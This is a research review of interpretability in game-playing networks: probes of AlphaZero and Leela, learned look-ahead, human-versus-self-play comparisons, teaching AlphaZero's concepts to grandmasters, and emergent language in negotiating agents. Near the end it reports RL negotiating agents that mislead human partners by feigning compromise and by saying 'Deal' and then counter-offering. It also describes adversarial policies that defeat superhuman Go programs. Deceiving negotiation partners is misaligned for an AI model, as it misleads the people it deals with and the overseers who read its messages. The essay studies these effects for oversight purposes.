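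The transformer trained on positions from human games, but it learned to predict an engine's evaluations of moves. Like AlphaZero, it had to judge how good moves were, and nothing in its training required its reasons to be understandable to people. The decline could therefore come from training for accuracy, with or without human data.

The decline could also occur because the transformer's last layers do their ordinary work of turning a position and a candidate move into a forecast of the chance of winning. Lomasov and colleagues applied two of their three probing methods only to the activations from which the network makes this forecast. Those activations need not encode whether a knight has an outpost, even if the outpost contributed to the forecast. The third method used activations from the whole input and showed a similar decline, but it was less accurate overall and had few examples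 to learn from.

The study also compares layers within one network, so it can't show that stronger networks have less human-like concepts than weaker ones. It describes no probes of the raw board or an untrained network. Without these baselines, it is hard to tell how much of the 85% reflects concepts the transformer computed rather than information the probes could have read from the board.

In another test, Lomasov and colleagues used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, making memorised openings useless. When they trained probes on standard chess and tested them on Chess960, the best accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They take this as evidence that the transformer relies on memorised patterns. But the probes had also seen only standard positions, so they may account for some of the drop. Probes trained on Chess960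 did no better on outposts, at 72.5%, but they were trained on only 40 examples of each concept.

Changes with depth also occur in Maia-3, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) found that raising the rating from 700 to 2500, without changing the network's weights, moved the computation behind knight forks (moves that attack two pieces at once) an average of 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. This result shows where the computation happens but not whether concepts become unreadable. To isolate the effect of human data, researchers need to compare otherwise similar networks trained with and without human games.

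The AlphaZero results are also an imperfect test of Olah's conjecture that human concepts become harder to find above human level. The late fall in the score for threats fits the conjecture, but most concepts remained readable as training continued. The strength of the probed network is also unclear, because AlphaZero's superhuman play depends on search. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between chess programs, AlphaZero was rated 2,470 with search and 1,777 when its network chose moves alone. The network alone solved 56.1% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% with search. Human concepts may therefore be easy to find partly because the network plays well below the level of the full system.

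### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The probes of AlphaZero cannot show that it uses the concepts they find, and it is difficult to test a single concept by changing the board. For example, if a queen is pinned, meaning that it blocks an attack on its own king, moving it out of danger also puts the king in check, so an experimenter can't tell which change affected the network.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provides causal evidence from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. The paper studies the network that proposes the engine's moves, without the search. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. This version learned from games that an earlier Leela model had produced with search, so its training data came from self-play,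 not from people.

Jenner and colleagues investigated whether the network looks ahead, as a human player does who thinks "if I go there, they take, and then I have checkmate". They collected about 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

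To test this, they changed each position slightly so that the best move was different, and recorded the network's activations. They then copied the activations for one square into a run on the original position and measured the effect on the correct move. At layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

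A connection in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the second move back to that of the first. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million similar numbers, and setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. After layer 12, a simple probe could predict the second move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a randomly initialised network.

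This is stronger evidence than a probe alone because changing the information changed the move. But the puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, and the network had solved all of them, so the experiment doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. It also doesn't explain the full procedure.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that Leela's network looks ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although the evidence at that distance was weak. The network also appeared to consider alternative lines of play, and the mechanisms varied greatly with the type of position. Probe accuracy for future moves dropped sharply at the last layer, which Cruz suggests is because the final stages mostly need the immediate move. The network seems to use information about future moves and then stop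 representing it in a form that probes can easily read, which makes the same explanation more plausible for threats in AlphaZero.

A network can also compute a useful plan but choose a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer of the same Leela network into move probabilities, as if the later layers did not exist. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the network still looked ahead in them. Probes could predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting the connection in layer 12 still lowered the probability of the correct move.

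Sandmann and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a learned preference for safe play. Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move. To measure the preference, they calculated how much the moves favoured at each layer would change Stockfish 8's scores for king safety and threats. In later layers, the favoured moves increasingly protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. When the researchers adjusted the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led the network to solve 519 more but caused 129 new failures.

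The training objective did not favour these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. The network had probably learned a heuristic that works in most games and applied it to positions where it fails.

Here, human concepts helped explain what the later layers were doing, and changing the activations in line with those concepts often corrected the move. This is some evidence against the idea that later layers become incomprehensible to humans. But someone who looked only at the middle layers would have found the winning plan and wrongly expected the network to play it.

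## Go and chess networks trained with and without human games

Probing AlphaZero alone can't show what the lack of human data changed, because McGrath and colleagues had no human-trained version to compare it with. The closest comparison comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties.

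### Go terms in two networks

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, a website where volunteers commented on weaker players' games. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards came with 458,182 comments. The researchers ran the commented positions through two networks, one trained to imitate human moves from 228,000 games and the other, the open-source program ELF OpenGo, trained through self-play. For each of 30 common Go terms, they trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained the term.

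Most comments don't mention any given term, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right most of the time. Tomlin and colleagues therefore used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random position whose comment contains the term higher than a random position whose comment doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose two positions with the term score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.1. The position with the term scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

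| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Empty space surrounded by a group | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

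The average score for all the terms was 0.68 for the imitation network and 0.70 for the self-play network. For four patterns, such as walls of stones, that the researchers detected with simple rules, the averages were 0.96 and 0.98. The two networks' scores for individual words had a correlation of 0.97.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it could come from the words themselves. "Up" is hard to predict from any network because of its everyday meaning, while a nearly empty board makes it likely that a comment will mention the opening. The similar averages are better evidence, because probes on the self-play network should have done much worse if it lacked human concepts.

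The networks differed in more than their training data. The imitation network played at the level of a good amateur, while ELF OpenGo is superhuman. They had different architectures and inputs. The imitation network received the board as 7 grids, which marked each stone's liberties and any ko, while ELF OpenGo received 17, which included earlier positions. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that this difference in input may explain the gap for ko. ELF OpenGo also did better on atari, even though the imitation network received the number of liberties directly. ELF OpenGo's greater strength could explain its small overall advantage, or could hide a small loss caused by training without human games.

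In both networks, the terms were easiest to predict from later layers, whereas some chess concepts faded in AlphaZero's later layers. This suggests that such fading is not a general result of self-play. As with AlphaZero, probes alone can't show whether either network used these concepts.

### A self-play network and its human-trained twin

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compares the behaviour of more closely matched networks. It introduced AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. The researchers also trained a second network with the same architecture to predict moves in human games from the KGS online server, and tested both networks on professional games.

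The matching network trained on human games preferred the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network. AlphaGo Zero was still the better player, and beat the human-trained program within its first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues took these results as a sign that it might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". But a gap of 5.3 percentage points is modest for a game with up to 361 possible moves, especially since only the human-trained network had been trained to predict human moves.

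More self-play didn't steadily make the program worse at predicting professionals' moves either. A larger version, trained for 40 days instead of three, predicted 51.3% of them. Its size, its longer training or both could explain the improvement. The paper is inconsistent about whether the twin or AlphaGo Zero better predicted the winners of professional games. Its main text describes the twin as better, but its table gives the twin a higher error, 0.207 compared with 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero.

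AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered human opening knowledge and then departed from some of it. Silver and colleagues traced five common joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players study, as they appeared during self-play. After 47 hours, the program's most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals often play, an invasion at the point three lines from each edge. It later switched to a new variation, but professionals can still study its moves on the board.

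AlphaGo Zero learned Go concepts in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are chases where one player repeatedly threatens to capture a fleeing group, often in a zigzag across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

Training on human games doesn't necessarily make ladders easy for a network to learn. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on 1 million games between strong human players. One was a convolutional network, the type used in AlphaGo Zero. A probe on its activations correctly predicted the outcome of 59.15% of ladders, with uncertain answers counted as wrong. The other network had transformer blocks in place of three of the ten convolutional blocks, and the figure rose to 80.01%. Convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring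 points, so a signal needs many layers to cross the board, while transformer blocks can connect distant points directly. Architecture is therefore at least part of the reason ladders are hard for convolutional networks.

### Human moves in chess

Chess offers a similar comparison between Leela, trained through self-play, and Maia, which adapts Leela's network but learns from human games. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) describe nine Maia models, each trained on 12 million online games by players in a narrow rating range. They tested the models on other human games, excluding early opening moves and moves made in a hurry.

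The best Maia model matched 52.9% of the moves made by the group of human players it predicted best. Leela's highest score was 46.0%, and Stockfish's was 41.1%. Leela matched more human moves as it became stronger. Its weakest version never exceeded 26.3%, because it still played almost at random. Leela's strongest version chose the same move as the top-rated Maia model in 63% of positions, about as often as it agreed with a somewhat weaker version of itself (62%). It agreed with the strongest Stockfish in only 47%.

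Some of Maia's advantage over Leela may come from design choices rather than from training on human games. Maia predicts moves without a search, and adding even a small search reduced its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, about the size of its lead over Leela. Giving Maia the moves that led up to a position raised its accuracy by about 3 points.

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a single model to predict the moves of players at many levels. The table shows the percentage of human moves that each program matched. The groups run from weaker to stronger players, and the columns for Stockfish, Leela and Maia show results for the highest-rated version of each that was tested.

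| Players | Stockfish | Leela | Maia | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 36.9% | 40.0% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| Advanced | 39.8% | 44.3% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Master | 44.6% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

Leela trails Maia-2 by about 12 points for the weakest group but only 6 for the strongest. This would be expected if self-play and human experience both lead towards good moves. Human data matters more for predicting players who often miss those moves, because training to win does not reward a network for learning which mistakes people make. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that Maia was better than Leela even at predicting serious mistakes.

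Matching moves is also a limited measure of whether people can understand a program. Two players may choose the same move for different reasons, and many moves are nearly forced. Every model did better in positions with one clearly best move. An unexpected move counts as a failure even if people can easily explain it afterwards.

### Encoding a concept and acting on it

Hex shows why evidence about concepts can't replace evidence about behaviour. Two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. One basic concept is the bridge, two of a player's pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. Another is the dead cell, an empty cell that can't affect the result whoever fills it.

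In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied nine such concepts in a program trained with AlphaZero's method. They measured how accurately probes could distinguish boards with and without each concept, then subtracted the accuracy of probes fitted to scrambled versions of the boards. They also built 100 test positions for each concept. In tests of concepts that help connect pieces, such as the bridge, the program would lose the game unless it used the concept. To pass the tests for dead cells, it only had to avoid filling them.

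By the end of training, the program encoded the connecting concepts and could use all of them to win. Dead cells were harder to read from its activations, and it made pointless moves in about 25% of the tests. This may be because a wasted move in a won position still leads to a win, so the reward doesn't discourage it. A human opponent could find such a move baffling and look for a plan that doesn't exist.

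Behaviour also improved earlier in training than the probe scores did. Lovering and colleagues think a useful concept emerges first in the search and later in the network, as the network learns to predict the moves the search selects. A probe of the network could therefore miss something the whole program can already do.

The probes worked best in the final layers for concepts that could decide the game immediately, and in the middle layers for concepts that mattered over the longer term. The same pattern could explain why AlphaZero's chess network stops representing imbalance in its later layers, since the mix of pieces matters over many moves. It is a weaker explanation for why the network's representation of threats fades, because threats usually matter at once.

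Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether a failure to recognise a concept caused a failure to use it. They also had no network trained on human Hex games, so we can't attribute the wasted moves to the absence of human data. People who play for a large margin or dislike wasting moves might pass on that preference through their games, but rewarding a network only for winning doesn't teach it that preference.

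### Encircling groups in Go

Superhuman Go programs also have a weakness that can make them lose. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a range of them misjudge certain large groups that form a ring around enemy stones, treating the ring as safe when the opponent is about to capture it. The researchers discovered the error by training a program to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. One researcher, a Go expert, then learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

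Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. In the first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, started from positions with these rings. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker, but retrained attackers beat it with variations of the attack. The second repair alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the final attacker still won 42% of games, even when the defender searched far more than it needed for superhuman play. The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which lost 78% of its games to an adapted attacker. The repairs made successful attacks harder but did not prevent them.

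Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they also mention deep learning in general. A program that plays only against itself may never explore positions it misjudges, because its opponent misjudges them too. In this explanation, the problem is a lack of varied opponents rather than a lack of human data. The explanation resembles the diversity hypothesis that networks need varied training to develop interpretable features.

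Training on human games does not reliably prevent networks from misjudging the rings, which suggests that the absence of human games is not the main cause. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned only from human games, yet it lost 70.44% of 720 games that started with a ring already on the board. A version with transformer blocks, trained on the same human data, lost 23.91%, so architecture can make a large difference. The improved version's true weakness may be greater, because the researchers did not train a new attacker against it. Both networks were also much smaller than KataGo's.

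None of these experiments links the weakness to missing human data. A direct test would train one network on human games and another with the same architecture through self-play, match them for strength, and train a new attacker against each. Human games might not help much, since large rings are rare in them too. Tseng and colleagues point out that a person can easily tell a novice how to defend against the attack, but game records contain only the moves.

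## Teaching AlphaZero's new concepts to grandmasters

If a system trained without human data has concepts that people lack, one remedy is to teach people those concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to four chess grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025.

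"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" looks for machine-only concepts, meaning knowledge encoded in AlphaZero that people don't have. These include both new ideas and new combinations of familiar ones, so a machine-only concept could consist of parts that every chess player knows, such as a weakened king and a sacrifice.

### Finding a concept without a label

A probe needs labelled examples, which people can't provide for a concept they don't know, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search to generate them. They started with positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one, so the disagreements probably involved something AlphaZero learned late in training.

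In each position, the researchers took the search's chosen line and compared it with worse lines, which the search had rated lower or visited less. They ignored pairs that the search rated about equally, since the choice between those may be arbitrary. They then looked for a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer, that gives the chosen line at least as high a score as the worse line at every step:

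minimise Σ |vᵢ| subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is the same for the worse line. Minimising the sum keeps the vector sparse, as the penalty did in the earlier probes. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers also added worse lines that branch off at later moves, which leaves fewer vectors that satisfy all the constraints.

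Setting every weight to zero satisfies all the constraints as written but is useless, so a working version has to rule it out, for example by requiring a minimum gap. Suppose a layer has two activations, and their values for the chosen line exceed those for the worse line by (2, 0) after one move and (1, 0.5) after two. If v·(z⁺ − z⁻) must be at least 1, the solution with the smallest L1 norm is v = (1, 0), which uses only the first activation.

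A real layer has thousands of activations, but a short line of play gives only a few constraints. Many vectors can separate the lines in one position without meaning anything in another, so most of the work is filtering them.

### Testing whether a concept is teachable

The first filter tests whether a concept can help a weaker network. To find examples of the concept, called prototypes, the researchers searched for other positions in which the same vector separates the chosen line from a worse one. The weaker network, called the student, was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the full version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the full network's move probabilities on some prototypes, then measured how often the two agreed on the rest.

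As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any lesson from a stronger player might help. In the published examples, students trained on prototypes improved more. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. They also improved more on random positions, which suggests that some of the benefit wasn't specific to the concept.

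This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link the figure to the 20% rule, so it doesn't mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts can't be taught. Some of the rejected vectors may represent ideas that earlier versions already had.

### Testing whether a concept is new

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they cover. Points on a flat sheet of paper have rank 2, however many there are. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. The ranks of the raw boards were almost identical, at 728 and 730, so more varied positions alone don't explain the difference.

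A higher rank is only indirect evidence of new concepts. Rank counts all directions, including any that don't correspond to ideas or affect AlphaZero's moves. The network may also respond in more varied ways to the kinds of position found in its own games, because it trained on them. And human games may not show everything grandmasters understand, since a player may see a plan but reject it as too risky.

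To test individual concepts, the researchers tried to rebuild each vector v from the k main directions in each set of games:

novelty = (error using k directions from human games) − (error using k directions from AlphaZero's games)

For example, errors of 0.30 and 0.22 give a novelty score of 0.08. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both. The comparison favours AlphaZero somewhat, because the vectors came from its games.

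Neither filter shows that learning without human data gave AlphaZero these concepts. A network that started with human games and then improved through self-play might have learned them too.

### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world championship title. Kramnik had worked on the earlier probing study, so he already knew AlphaZero's play well.

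The study had three phases. First, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers didn't name or describe the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, including the repeats in the second phase.

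| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last score as 44% (7 out of 16). The journal version changed the count to 7 out of 15 but still lists a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits the preprint's count. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

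Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles have a standard error of at least 0.32 under the usual formula. The average gain might still be significant, but a sign test, which uses only whether each score rose or fell, gives a p-value of about 0.11.

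### One concept learned and one missed

For one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. In one of the puzzles missed at first, the player developed a bishop to e3, a natural move towards the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour leaves Black's pawn on h6, where it weakens the king's defences, though the extra bishop move seems to waste time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on its original square.

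In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero played a quiet queen move to d2, partly to prepare a pawn sacrifice on b4, right in front of White's king. The grandmaster thought the queen move was useful but called the plan to push the b-pawn "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. When they mapped how the concept relates to known ones, they found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The combination of these familiar ideas surprised the grandmaster.

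The preprint also describes a concept that one grandmaster failed to learn. The grandmaster found a pawn advance to g4 in one puzzle but missed an advance to a4 in another. The two moves are on opposite sides of the board and look unrelated. The grandmaster may have found g4 for ordinary chess reasons, without seeing whatever connects it to a4 in AlphaZero's network.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess website Lichess, questions whether the players' mistakes came from missing concepts. Strong players often know an idea and see it on the board, but reject it because they miss one critical move in their calculation. The bishop puzzle fits this objection well, because provoking a weakness is an old idea and its value here depends on the difference one pawn makes several moves later.

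### Learning or practice

The human study had no control group. Some of the student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but every grandmaster studied the concepts being tested. Some of the grandmasters' improvement could therefore have come from practice with this type of puzzle. They may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they argue that top players search for such moves anyway.

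Puzzle difficulty may also explain the gains. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random, so neither set should have been systematically easier. But each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so one or two easy ones in the last phase could account for a gain. Each player also studied different concepts, so it is impossible to tell whether a gain came from a teachable concept or a quick learner.

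A better design would show some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, then test everyone on the same new puzzles. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) uses a similar design to teach forks and pins to chess learners. One group gets real explanations, another gets placebo explanations, and a third gets only the recommended moves.

An experiment with a simpler task provides controlled evidence that people can learn from a machine's discoveries. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 people to collect points by moving through networks of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. A program trained with RL found this strategy within five minutes, but only one of 600 people in the all-human groups did.

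The researchers created 30 populations of five generations each, in which people learned by watching a player from the generation before. Half of the populations included three machine players, all in the first generation. People were still using the machines' strategy in the last generation in 9 of those 15 populations, but it died out in the other 6. Only 1 of the 15 human-only populations found the strategy.

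The comparison isolates the machines' influence, which the grandmaster study can't do. But this strategy can be explained in one sentence, and learners could see from the scores that it worked. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that people keep a machine's discovery only if they can learn it and recognise its advantage. Both are much harder with a long-term sacrifice in chess.

Go professionals have been learning from superhuman programs outside the laboratory for years. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly unsettled areas of the board depended on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's victories, and then stayed above its earlier level, close to that of a self-play program. But it had started to rise around 2008, so AlphaGo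 can't be the whole explanation. Human error rates still rose as fights accumulated, which suggests that professionals adopted more complex positions without fully mastering them.

### Teaching as a countermeasure

Unlike most remedies for drift, teaching people the system's concepts leaves the system unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the system's performance. It also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which human concepts the system should keep.

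The method's main weakness for oversight is that it covers only some of AlphaZero's concepts. The teachability filter keeps concepts that a weaker network can learn from examples, and even after this filtering, the grandmasters missed more than half of the final puzzles. Concepts that fail the filter remain unexplained, and they may matter just as much to AlphaZero's decisions. Teaching also takes a lot of expert effort, since the study used four of the world's best players to test 13 concepts. In a field where no human is close to the system's level, there may be nobody qualified to learn its concepts.

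A grandmaster can also find AlphaZero's move without knowing why AlphaZero chose it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which the learner predicts whether a concept is present in new examples. This would be more useful to an overseer than matching a move.

An overseer must also recognise when the system is wrong. The grandmasters treated AlphaZero's lines as correct, and the researchers scored the grandmasters' answers against those lines. A Go player who learned to judge groups exactly as KataGo does could also learn to trust ring-shaped groups that are doomed. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), an analysis of earlier experiments, found that feedback about outcomes was associated with better results from combining people and AI when the AI also gave explanations.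 Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Lessons for overseers should therefore probably cover the system's failures.

### Repeating the work and finding words

Outside researchers can't repeat the study exactly, because DeepMind doesn't share AlphaZero's code or games. The nearest follow-up, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024), used Leela. Poupart also compared good lines with worse ones, but trained a second network to break Leela's activations into features that the lines shared and features that set them apart. A probe on all these features could barely tell good lines from worse ones. Its F1 score was 0.58, and guessing would give about 0.5. The features Poupart illustrates involve familiar ideas, such as protecting pieces and threats from rooks. Poupart didn't try to teach the features to players.

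Schut and colleagues taught through puzzles partly because they had no words for the concepts. Language models might supply some. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain why the engine Stockfish 18 preferred one move to another. Each explanation had to be a rule that was true of positions reached through the better move and false of positions reached through a worse one. The researchers also tested each rule on near misses, which start with the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups.

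Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked directly. One of its rules checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, which was also true of every near miss. Its score rose to 29.6% when it built a collection of general rules, tested them on 200,000 positions and then chose the ones that fitted the move. Fifteen titled players preferred explanations made this way in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, although the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) included 50%.

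Press and Golubev point out that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning. An explanation could teach people good chess without matching that reasoning. The model in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) explains its own moves instead of another program's, but it could also misstate its reasons for them.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people need new words for machine concepts. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added such words to a language model. They trained each word on examples of a concept, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, then asked the model what the word meant. The concepts included familiar ones such as flattery and incorrect answers, so this was an easier test than putting AlphaZero's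 plans into words. Many of the model's descriptions made sense to people, but it also gave some synonyms that seemed unrelated to the concept and still produced the same behaviour.

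## Negotiating agents and codes invented from scratch

Unlike AlphaZero, a negotiating agent has to communicate to succeed, because a deal requires both sides to understand the same offer. But if both sides are machines, they don't have to use words as people do. The best-known example is a 2017 Facebook experiment, which newspapers reported as the invention of a secret language.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

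In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide five to seven items by exchanging messages in English. Each side has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points. For example, one side might value a book at 6, a hat at 4 and three balls at nothing, while the other values the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. If the first side takes the book and the hat, it earns 10 points and the other earns 6. Both earn nothing if they fail to agree or if they report different deals.

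The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to predict the dialogues word by word. This imitation model wrote fluent English but compromised too easily. They then used RL to improve one copy of the model through conversations with another copy. After each conversation, every word the learning agent had written received a credit of

γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the conversation, t is the word's position and γ is 0.95. If the agent scores 8 when its average is 5, the last word gets a credit of 3, and a word ten places earlier gets 3 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 1.8. Training makes words with positive credit more likely.

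Lewis and colleagues also tried planning. Before each turn, the agent generated 10 possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the highest expected score. The table shows each agent's average score followed by its partner's, with failed negotiations counting as zero.

| Agent | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
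|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| RL | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| RL with planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues conclude that agents trained with RL outperform imitators in negotiations with people. The RL agents did score higher in completed deals and relative to their partners, but their total points were slightly lower because more people walked away. They tended to repeat the same demand, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. Training had adapted their behaviour to a machine partner, though they still wrote readable English.

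Some messages were also misleading. In one negotiation, an agent that valued only the hats first asked for everything except the ball. It then gave up the books as if compromising, and got all 10 points. An overseer could understand every word and still be wrong about what the agent valued. Agents that combined RL with planning also sometimes opened a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned from the human dialogues that partners rarely keep bargaining after such words. This resembles pragmatic drift, because the agents used ordinary English words but not for their usual purpose.

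### Why the language diverged

Lewis and colleagues found that updating both agents led the agents away from human language, so in the final experiments they updated only one. They also made one update on the human dialogues after every four RL updates.

A game with two words shows why the partner matters. Suppose a speaker has to tell a listener whether to pick a hat or a ball. The speaker uses "hat" and "ball" with their English meanings with probability p and swaps them otherwise. The listener interprets them in the English way with probability q and swaps them otherwise. They succeed if both use the English meanings or both swap them, so

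success = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

As with the swapped colour words earlier, a fully reversed code (p and q both 0) earns the same reward as English (p and q both 1).

The success rate changes by 2q − 1 for each unit increase in p. If the listener is fixed at q = 0.9, the change is 0.8, so every step towards English helps the speaker. If both agents learn from a random start and q happens to be 0.45, the change is −0.1, so the speaker does better by moving towards the reversed code. Training with a fixed partner that learned from human dialogues therefore favours English indirectly, because the partner has to understand the learning agent, while updating the learning agent on human dialogues favours English directly.

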